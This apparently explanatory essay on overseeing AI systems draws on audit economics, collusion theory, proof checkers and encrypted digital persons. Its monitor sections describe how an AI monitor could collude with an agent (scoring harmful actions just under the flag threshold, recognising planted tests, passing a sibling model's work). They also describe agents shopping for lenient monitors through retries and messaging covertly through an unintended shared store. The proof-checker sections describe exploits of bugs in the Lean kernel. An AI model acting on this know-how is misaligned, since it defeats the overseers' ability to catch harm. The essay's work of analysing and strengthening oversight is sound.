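The deterrence condition is the hardest part to apply to AI, because it requires someone who weighs G against P. An AI company does, so inspections backed by fines could deter its managers from breaking a safety rule. But most of the misconduct that Anthropic and OpenAI have found in their agents doesn't seem to involve this kind of weighing. For example, no penalty would have stopped an agent that deleted the wrong branch because it misread an instruction. Audits still help in these cases by finding faults that the developer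 can fix.

The prospect of shutdown or retraining might deter a more calculating agent, if it cared about either. Nobody knows how to measure that concern, so nobody can estimate P. Copying makes deterrence even harder. If a thousand copies share a goal and the overseer shuts down only the one it catches, the group loses a thousandth of its members, while a single success may benefit them all. The penalty would have to fall on all the copies to have much effect. That might be acceptable for ordinary software, but if the copies were digital persons, it would mean punishing 999 of them for what one did.

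## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the problem of collusion

An inspection plan like the IAEA's works only if the inspectors report what they find, and many pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did not. Four economists worked with the state's regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid, and tested the new system on a random half of the plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

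### Auditors who worked for the polluters

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could revoke the firm's licence for a false report.

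But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants wanted clean reports, so auditors competed by being lenient and cheap. Most of the plants in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements, unannounced, at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

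The false readings also clustered just below the dust limit. Auditors put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that range passes without looking too good to be true. A dishonest AI monitor might similarly let something through by scoring it just below the threshold for a flag. A cluster of scores there wouldn't prove dishonesty, since the untrusted system may be aiming for that range, but some of those cases would be worth auditing.

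### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old rules still applied to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the plants had to accept them. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which visits the engineers would repeat. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

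False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the drop in pollution as 28%.

The evidence that auditors reported more honestly is stronger than the evidence that plants polluted less. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Much of the average reduction also comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

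The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because an honest report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When the board's own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly where they faced re-checks and a fixed fee than where the plant was their customer, so the reform didn't work by attracting better people. A firm's good record under the new system therefore didn't show how it behaved elsewhere, and the same could be true of an AI monitor that can tell when someone is checking its work.

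Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, though something else could have changed that year. Higher pay alone probably wasn't enough. The reform raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees, while doing the measurements properly added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would have attracted business.

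The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from better health. But honest auditors couldn't help with plants that nobody audited, just as the IAEA's careful checks at Tuwaitha didn't help with Tarmiya. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and there are signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old one.

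Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India has since written random selection into national rules, which also bar auditors from checking projects where they have financial ties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules still don't correct the auditors' incentives and leave the government too free to override an audit. It suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits instead.

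Two years may also be too short to show whether the effect lasts. Duflo and colleagues warn that it could fade if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections, badly aimed

In the same years, the team tried the more obvious remedy of sending government inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants, on the condition that the extra visits also be assigned at random. Recently retired staff of the board did much of the extra work, and visits to the average plant in the group rose from about two a year to four, according to 3ie (2019).

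Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose, and the extreme violators were the ones it punished. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated heavily on those it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers modelled this behaviour and estimated that an inspection chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model being roughly right. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

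Randomness helped in the audit experiment, where it served a different purpose. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a friendly auditor, and random re-checks measured how truthful each auditor was. The extra inspections were meant to find and deter polluters, and a regulator with even a rough idea of where to look does that better by inspecting likely polluters than by choosing plants at random. For AI systems too, random audits are most useful for testing the monitor, while checking the outputs and actions with the highest scores is usually a better way to find harm.

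### What it costs to make honesty pay

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Tirole (1985) asked when a supervisor is worth hiring. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor examines a sample and tells the employer how many were faulty. The employer sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the employer could see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, it could get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a flat wage, because the supervisor would gain nothing by lying. The employer could then base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report.

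Secret payments ruin this arrangement. A worker who would lose money from a bad report will give the supervisor part of that money for a good one, which leaves both better off. In the most extreme version of the example, every report is good and the supervisor is of no use to the employer. The employer does better if they can later observe something that depends on the true quality of the parts, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on it too. In Gujarat, the re-checks provided this later observation.

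A simple formula shows how much honesty costs. Let L be the most that the supervised party would pay to avoid an honest report. Secret favours are often worth less to the person who receives them than they cost to give, so let k be the fraction of the value that reaches the supervisor. If the supervisor earns a reward w for reporting misconduct, and a cover-up has a chance c of coming to light and costing the supervisor P, then honesty pays when

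w + cP > kL.

Suppose a plant would pay up to 500,000 rupees to avoid a closure order, and half the value of a bribe reaches the auditor. Without re-checks, the reward for an honest report would have to be more than 250,000 rupees, over five times the whole fee in the reformed system. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a re-check exposes a false report and costs the auditor a licence worth a million rupees. The expected loss is 200,000 rupees, so a reward of just over 50,000 is enough.

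A large reward for each violation gives auditors who can fake evidence a reason to invent violations, or to demand money for not inventing them. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem because it depended on agreement with the re-checks, so an auditor couldn't expect to earn more by exaggerating a plant's pollution.

Tirole expects secret rewards for collusion to be mostly non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French state offices and factories, where foremen usually sided with their workers and told managers little. He argues that long relationships make such alliances easier to maintain, which would explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

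Two AI models have no obvious way to pay each other, but a monitor could collude without a bribe if both models have the same goal, because the other model's success would advance its own goal. The right-hand side of the formula is then the value of that success to the monitor, which nobody knows how to measure.

### When an AI monitor passes something harmful

A log entry can show that a monitor passed a harmful action, but not why. Most often, the monitor probably made an honest mistake and didn't see the harm. It may also have been persuaded by an agent's confident claim to have permission. A monitor may be biased towards a sibling model, meaning a copy of itself or a model with similar training, and find its work more reasonable than the same work from a stranger, even without intending to help it. In deliberate collusion, the monitor recognises the harm and passes the action anyway.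 METR's investigators couldn't be sure why their AI analysts wrote too charitably about other agents.

An overseer can investigate why a monitor missed a harmful action by changing one condition at a time and running the monitor again. If it flags the action once the agent's explanations are removed, those explanations probably persuaded it. If it is stricter when the action appears to come from another company's model, that suggests sibling bias. The test for bias has to change more than the name on the work, since a model may recognise its sibling's style. If the monitor can't find the harm even when told roughly where to look, it probably made an honest mistake.

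Collusion is much harder to identify than the other failures, because a capable colluder can imitate any of them. In experiments, AI models have sometimes covered for other models.

### Which safeguards carry over

Some of Gujarat's safeguards worked because auditors wanted money and feared losing their licences, but others would work even on a reviewer that has no motives.

| Safeguard | Does the monitor have to respond to incentives? | Main use | Main weakness |
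| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted test cases | No | Measuring how often the monitor misses harm | A colluding monitor may recognise them |
| Monitors from separate developers | No | Avoiding sibling bias and shared blind spots | Developers train on much of the same text |
| Random assignment of monitors | No | Stopping an agent from preparing for one monitor | An agent may retry until it gets a lenient one |
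| Re-checks of a random sample | Only for deterrence | Finding and correcting wrong verdicts | The re-checker may be fooled or collude too |
| Bonuses and penalties | Yes | Making honesty the better choice | Nobody knows what an AI monitor values |

Planted cases are the easiest way to measure honest error. If a monitor catches all of 100 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 3% of similar cases. Planted cases are less reliable when a colluding monitor is trying to look honest. Suppose it recognises 90% of them as tests and flags those, but passes everything it takes for real misconduct by its ally. It will fail 10% of the tests, the same share as an honest monitor with a 10% miss rate, even though the honest monitor would catch 90% of real cases and the colluding one would catch none.

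Re-checking real items can expose that difference, because the overseer doesn't have to write a convincing fake. A stronger reviewer, or a person with more time, re-examines items the monitor passed. This is slow when misconduct is rare, and it worked well in Gujarat partly because false readings were so common there.

Random assignment of auditors can be adapted to AI monitors. An AI agent doesn't hire its monitor, but it can learn what a particular monitor tends to miss, or rely on a closely related model to be lenient. If Claude Code assigned one of five monitors at random to each action, and one of the five was lenient, an agent would have a 20% chance of getting that one. If it could try three times with a fresh draw each time, the chance would rise to 49%. Retries would let the agent shop for a lenient monitor, much as a plant could shop for a lenient auditor when it chose and paid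 its own. A sensible rule would send a retry back to the monitor that blocked the first attempt, or treat a block by any monitor as final until a person has reviewed it.

Bonuses and penalties are the hardest to transfer, for the same reason that deterrence was hard to apply to agents. But a developer, unlike an employer, can train the monitor directly on its mistakes, which can make it more accurate whether or not it has preferences. The developer can train only on mistakes that someone has found, though. If the monitor can tell which items people are likely to re-check, training may make it more careful only with those, much as the audit firms behaved well at one set of plants and badly at another.

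Gujarat's incentives apply almost unchanged to AI companies. A company that picks its own monitor, pays to run it and loses work to every false alarm has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Outside evaluators who need the company to invite them back are in a position rather like the old auditors', even if the company doesn't pay them. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and have someone else repeat part of their work. There is good evidence that the people who run companies and evaluation firms respond to fees, fines and lost business.

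### Would many different monitors stick together?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, thinks overseers can avoid collusion even among systems far more intelligent than people. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks, not as one mind with one goal. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from a section of that report, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely selfish AI.

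His answer relies on collusion being hard to organise. Two partners who know each other well and meet often can build trust. This is harder for a large group whose members have different abilities, information and roles, can't talk privately and don't remember earlier rounds. Each has to stay silent without knowing whether the others will, and one member who speaks up ruins the plan. The overseer can make speaking up more attractive than staying silent, for instance by asking some systems to find faults in others' work and scoring them on the faults they find. The overseer then gets reliable answers from the group without having to trust any single member.

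Some arithmetic shows why numbers and independence matter. Suppose ten monitors review an action, and one flag is enough to stop it. A monitor gets a reward r if it reports the harm. If all ten stay silent, each gets V from the success of the plot, and if anyone else reports, a silent monitor gets nothing. When each of the others stays silent with probability p, independently, silence pays only if

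p⁹V > r.

V has to be about 2.6 times r if each monitor is 90% likely to stay silent, and 512 times r if each is 50% likely to. Planted cases increase the required V further. If only one apparent opportunity in a thousand is real and the monitors can't tell which, V must be a thousand times larger again.

Critics of this argument dispute the assumption that the systems decide independently. Ten copies of one model will tend to reason in the same way, so each could infer, without exchanging messages, that if it stays silent, the others probably will too. If their choices matched perfectly, p⁹ would become 1, and collusion would be the better choice whenever V was larger than r. Sufficiently capable systems from different developers might also collude, though less directly, if each could predict how the others think and saw that they all had more to gain from cooperating with one another than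 from serving the overseer. The stakes could also be very unequal, because the reward for a correct report is small, while a system that wanted freedom from human control might value it enormously.

Neither side has proved its case. Drexler's argument seems strong for a large and varied group of narrow systems without memory, many of which may have no lasting goals that a plot could serve. It is much weaker for two copies of a general-purpose model, which is closer to what AI companies have sometimes used. The critics' argument works only if the monitors share a goal as well as a way of reasoning. Ten systems with different goals gain little from predicting one another perfectly. Unless the monitors can recognise the plants, planted cases also keep some of their value against perfectly matched monitors, because V still has to be a thousand times r.

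Large groups of monitors are also expensive to run, and they raise more false alarms. If each of ten monitors independently flags 1% of harmless actions, about 9.6% of harmless actions will get at least one flag. The overseer could cut that rate to about 0.4% by requiring two flags before stopping an action. But then one honest monitor could not stop an action that nine colluding monitors let through, and Drexler's argument depends on the overseer listening to the honest one.

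### Easy to trust, easy to mislead

A weak monitor avoids much of the collusion problem because it is unlikely to recognise a planted case or predict another model's choices. But it also misses more misbehaviour and is easier to persuade.

Suppose a weak monitor misses 40% of harmful actions and an honest strong one misses 10%, but the strong monitor might collude and pass everything. The strong monitor still misses fewer on average as long as the chance of collusion is below one in three. But this average counts all harmful actions equally, so it can understate the risk if the strong monitor colludes only on the most harmful one.

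The overseer could also run both monitors and act on a flag from either. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4% of harmful actions when the strong monitor is honest, and no more than 40% when it isn't. Using both also produces more false alarms. But the 40% figure comes from ordinary misconduct. An untrusted system that has worked out which harmful actions the weak monitor misses will stick to those, and if the strong monitor colludes with it, the pair may miss nearly all of them.

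## Machine-checked proofs, where a weak checker suffices

A program that checks a mathematical proof can be far less capable than the system that found it, because a fully written-out proof consists of steps so small that a simple program can check each one. The checker doesn't have to judge whether an action is harmful, a task in which a weak monitor is easy to mislead.

### How Lean checks a proof

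Lean is a programming language for writing programs and proofs. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid. People mostly write proofs using tactics, which are commands such as "simplify both sides" that search for a proof and translate it into the kernel's much simpler language. Tactics are complicated and may have bugs, but a faulty one normally produces a proof that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean isolates a small kernel to make the whole system more trustworthy.

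In the kernel's language, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose an agent has proved that every prime above 2 is odd and that 97 is a prime above 2. It can apply the first proof to the second to get a proof that 97 is odd. The kernel only has to check that the second proof establishes the condition the first one requires. If the agent instead supplies a proof that 97 is a prime above 1, the kernel rejects the step.

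The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Auto mode's monitor can wrongly conclude that a user authorised a deletion, but an agent can't use persuasion to get a proof with a gap past the kernel. The drawback is that the kernel also rejects correct proofs that omit steps a mathematician would consider obvious, so proof writers have to include them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

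Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, working in the later months with his former student Richard Taylor. The proof Wiles published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

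Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics or code.

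The agents split the argument into 29,511 smaller theorems and reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. The reviews missed some errors, much as AI monitors do. On the last morning, one agent approved a false statement because it had argued that a case was fine instead of working it out. Another agent worked through the case and found a counterexample. That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent realised that it had approved another false statement. Such mistakes could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement.

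The platform the agents used checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it depended on were true, so two theorems could each rely on the other in a circular argument. Anthropic therefore rebuilt everything as a single project that would fail to build if the proof contained any gaps or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then ran two outside tools. One, comparator, confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The other, a separately written kernel called nanoda, also accepted the proof.

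Nobody had to read the agents' reasoning to accept the result. The agents generated about six billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 150 years to read full-time. Anthropic published some excerpts but did not verify the mathematical claims in them. Claude said the proof isn't readable as mathematics either, and Anthropic released it without comments. A full build takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, which would probably cost a few tens of dollars to rent. METR's AI analysis of the OpenAI transcripts cost thousands of times as much, and the investigators still had to take much of that analysis on trust.

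### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after they received a bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that Comparator gave no protection against the bug.

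Nanoda, a second kernel, would have caught this bug if it had been up to date. It checked the part that Lean skipped, but the false proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. Lean4Lean, a third checker, had the same bug as Lean because its programmers had copied that part of Lean's design. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) proves parts of that kernel correct, but evidently not the part with this bug. So a second checker is most useful when it is written independently of the first.

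Lean can also settle a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company, which tests software security, used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's ordinary rules and its compiled code gave different results when extracting one small piece of a text. This is a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean displayed the blue ticks that mark a finished proof, but the list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled code, which would have made Anthropic's build fail.

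AI models are now helping to find these bugs. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Reporting such bugs makes the kernel safer, but an untrusted system that found one could conceal and exploit it. Reviewers, including Claude, spotted the trick in Kumar's disproof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether a false proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny within a year. A trick would be much harder to spot in 13 million lines, so nearly all the assurance for a proof that long comes from the checkers.

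The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem's statement in a trusted file and use comparator to build the proof in isolation from the rest of the computer. Even with a few bugs, this checking gives far stronger evidence about a proof than any AI monitor gives about an action. A kernel bug is a specific fault that someone can fix for good, whereas an AI monitor will probably still miss some harmful actions after every improvement.

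### Checking a product without recomputing it

Some calculations are also much easier to check than to do. Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and reports that the product is C. The schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications (10,000³). The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that needs about 300 million.

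The checker picks a random list r of 10,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r:

A(Br) = Cr

Each of the three products takes 10,000² = 100 million multiplications. If C is right, the two sides always agree.

If C is wrong, ABr and Cr differ at least half the time. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors, and suppose the entry in row i and column j isn't zero. In row i of Dr, that entry contributes either nothing or its full value, depending on whether the jth number in r is 0 or 1. Whatever the rest of the row adds up to, at most one of these two equally likely choices makes the total zero, and the other exposes the error.

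For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Of the four possible choices of r, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

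Twenty rounds with fresh random lists have at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of accepting a wrong answer. They take 6 billion multiplications, still less than a hundredth of the schoolbook total. An ordinary spot check takes 10,000 multiplications to recompute one entry of C, so with the multiplications used in one round it could recompute only 30,000 of the 100 million entries.

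| Method | Multiplications | Chance of missing one wrong entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompute 30,000 random entries | 300 million | 99.97% |
| One round of Freivalds' test | 300 million | 50% |
| 20 rounds of Freivalds' test | 6 billion | About 1 in a million |
| Recompute everything | 1 trillion | None |

Unlike a random audit, Freivalds' test uses every entry of C in its comparison, so having many correct entries doesn't make a single error harder to catch. This depends on the structure of matrix multiplication, and nobody knows how to combine a million agent actions into one sum that comes out wrong if any of them is harmful.

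The system also has to commit to C before it receives r. If it had r in advance, it could choose errors that cancel out. Similarly, fuel plants under IAEA safeguards have to enter their deliveries before they know whether an inspector will come.

### Interactive and zero-knowledge proofs

In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover random questions that only someone with a true claim can keep answering correctly. Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, randomly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see a difference in colour will always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times is again about one in a million, so 20 correct answers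 give the friend good evidence of a difference they can't see.

Computer scientists use the same idea to check long sums. Suppose a prover claims that x + xy, added up over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1, comes to 4. The correct total is 3. The checker asks the prover to add the y = 0 and y = 1 cases and send the resulting formula in x. The correct formula is 3x, which gives 0 + 3 = 3 when its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are added. To support the false total, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.

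The checker then picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15, but the true value is 21, so the prover has to defend a false claim about a shorter sum. The prover's formula and the true one agree only at x = 1, so if the checker picks from a billion numbers, the prover has a one in a billion chance of escaping in this round. After doing the same for y, the checker works out x + xy for the chosen numbers and finds the mismatch.

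This saves no work with two variables. With 40, the sum has about a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of the original formula.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, extended this method from sums to much more general calculations. They treat a calculation as a stack of layers, each using the results of the layer below. The prover states the final answer, and each round of questions reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer beneath it. The last claim is about the original input, which the checker already has. For calculations with a regular structure, the checker's work grows roughly with the size of the input plus the number of layers. Checking a trillion operations therefore takes little work if they are arranged in a thousand layers, but far more if they must happen one after another, because each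 then needs its own layer.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and wants to keep the colouring secret. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and puts each country's colour in a sealed envelope. The checker chooses two neighbouring countries and opens their envelopes. The prover then reshuffles the colours for the next round.

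If the colouring is invalid, at least one pair of neighbours has the same colour. On a map with 1,000 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error, and about 13,800 rounds cut the chance of missing it to one in a million. The checker never learns the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours in random order, which the checker could have made up alone. In practice, cryptography replaces the envelopes.

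An AI company could in principle use such a proof to show a regulator that it had run a particular monitor on a set of transcripts, without handing over the transcripts. Producing the proof would currently take much more computation than running the monitor, and the regulator would still need another way to know that the set was complete. A digital person with an encrypted mind might also be able to prove that it had followed a rule, if somebody could write the rule down precisely.

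### What the statement leaves out

A proof checker verifies the statement as written, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 also gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

Fermat's Last Theorem carries little of this danger because its statement fits on one line. The intermediate theorems are harder to read correctly. The agents proved some famous results only in the restricted form the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This doesn't weaken the final result, because the project also uses it to derive the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

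Software is a harder case. A general-purpose AI model rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*. The theorem covers every compression level and any input under one gigabyte. But it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so it would also be true of a program that never shrank a file. It also doesn't cover decompressing files the program didn't create, such as one an attacker has tampered with. A person can add these requirements once they think of them.

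Nobody can write a comparable statement for most of what an agent does. A specification for "clean up old branches" would have to define which branches the user meant, and Anthropic's monitor fails most often on that question. Even for the false police tip, where the harm was obvious, the precise rule is unclear. A rule against submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

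### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor may be unable to enforce even a perfectly precise rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances, so they can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and can't be remedied by anything the program does afterward.

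One rule that qualifies is "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until the first read, then allows everything except sending a message, and stops the program at the first attempt to send one. Any run that breaks the rule has a first forbidden message, which the monitor can block.

A monitor can't tell from a single run whether a program obeys the rule "reveal nothing about the secret". Suppose a program has access to a secret that is either 0 or 1. The secret is 1, and the monitor sees the program send a 1. The message reveals nothing if the program always sends 1, but it reveals the secret if the program copies it. The monitor sees the same run either way, because the difference lies in what the program would have sent if the secret had been 0. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*,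 therefore treat such rules as properties of a whole set of possible runs.

A monitor also can't enforce a rule if it can never tell that the rule has been broken. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is such a rule, because the answer could always come at the next step. Adding a deadline of 1,000 steps makes it enforceable, because the monitor can halt the program before step 1,001. A deadline in seconds doesn't work, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

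The usual way around the secrecy problem is to enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program from sending anything after it reads the secret file. This keeps the file's contents out of the program's messages, but it also blocks harmless messages that the user wanted to send.

Schneider's guarantee also requires the monitor to recognise every way of sending a message, including obscure ones, and to run where the program can't alter it. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared software store that OpenAI had not intended for communication, so a rule against sending messages could have missed them. The result applies only to guarantees, so a statistical monitor such as auto mode's can still flag a message as a likely leak from one run, though it may miss leaks and raise false alarms.

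An overseer who can repeat a run can detect leaks better than a monitor that watches it once. If the program is deterministic, the overseer can change only the secret, run it again and compare the messages. A difference proves a leak, but a match for one pair of secrets doesn't rule out a leak for another. AI agents often behave differently on identical inputs, so the overseer would need many runs to separate a leak from chance. An overseer can easily restart an agent in a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but can't replay a payment or a conversation with a real customer.

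## The encrypted digital person and what an overseer could still see

Restarting an AI agent from a saved point is a useful test, but doing the same to a digital person without their consent could be a serious abuse. Whoever holds the person's code could run thousands of copies in horrible conditions. They could also reset one copy again and again until it gave in to some demand, and unlike a human prisoner, the copy would not remember the earlier attempts.

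*Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) describes a defence that would let a digital person run on an enemy's computer and still control their surroundings and the number of copies of themselves. Nobody can build it yet, but it would shut out an overseer as thoroughly as an enemy, so the overseer would have to judge the person by what they do.

### A home on somebody else's computer

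The person lives in a simple virtual home and controls everything they see and feel there. They decide whether to hear a message and in what form. They can visit worlds that other people run, leave at any time, and pause themselves for as long as they like.

If a digital person ran as an ordinary program, the computer's owner could open it and read the person's memories. Homomorphic encryption prevents this, but it also encrypts the results of the calculation, so the person can't speak to outsiders unless the owner's machine contains the key. Christiano hides the key with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

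Obfuscation applies to calculations of a fixed length, and a life has no fixed length. Christiano therefore obfuscates a small controller that advances the person one step at a time. At each step, the owner's computer passes it the person's encrypted state and any new input. The controller then

1. checks its own signature on the state,
2. decrypts the state,
3. works out the person's next moment and anything they say or do,
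4. encrypts and signs the new state, and
5. returns the new state, along with the person's output in readable form.

The owner stores the state between steps but can't read it, and changing a single bit would make the signature check fail.

Most of the computation is in the third step, which simulates a brain. Obfuscation would make this step hopelessly slow, so Christiano would have the owner's computer run it under homomorphic encryption and leave the controller to check and decrypt the result. The owner can run any calculation on the encrypted brain, including one that copies the person's memories to the output, and a controller that decrypted whatever it received would reveal them. The owner must therefore also supply a short proof that the computer ran the right program. Sora and Enrico's *MachinaIO*, a proposal to build practical obfuscation, divides the work in the same way.

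### Stopping the owner from rewinding

The owner could still save the encrypted state, try a threat, restore the state if the threat failed, and repeat this with a billion other threats. The person would face each threat with no memory of the earlier ones. The controller would accept every attempt, since each is a valid continuation of the person's life.

Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter. Suppose the counter is at 500. When the owner submits a message, the device signs it with the number 500 and advances the counter to 501. The controller will only take step 500 with an input signed for step 500. If the owner restores the old state and tries a different message, the device signs it with 501 and the controller rejects it. The owner can replay the original message, but that only repeats what already happened. The digital person can permit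 a copy by naming a second device for it.

The person has to trust whoever made the device, and researchers have extracted secrets from many chips that manufacturers sold as secure. Christiano also suggests a simpler device, which holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. The controller turns each new input into an unpredictable string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the owner has to open on one of 100 devices. A different input would give a string that differs in about 50 places, where the owner has already opened the wrong secret. A third version, which Christiano gave at least 85% odds of working, would use quantum computers and need no trusted manufacturer.

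None of this stops the owner from switching the person off for good. A copy made before the encryption would also remain fully exposed, and an enemy might persuade the person to hand over their own code.

Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 by restarting it and changing the evidence it saw. With the counter in place, nobody could do this to a digital person without their permission, so overseers would lose a good method of investigation.

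### What encryption costs

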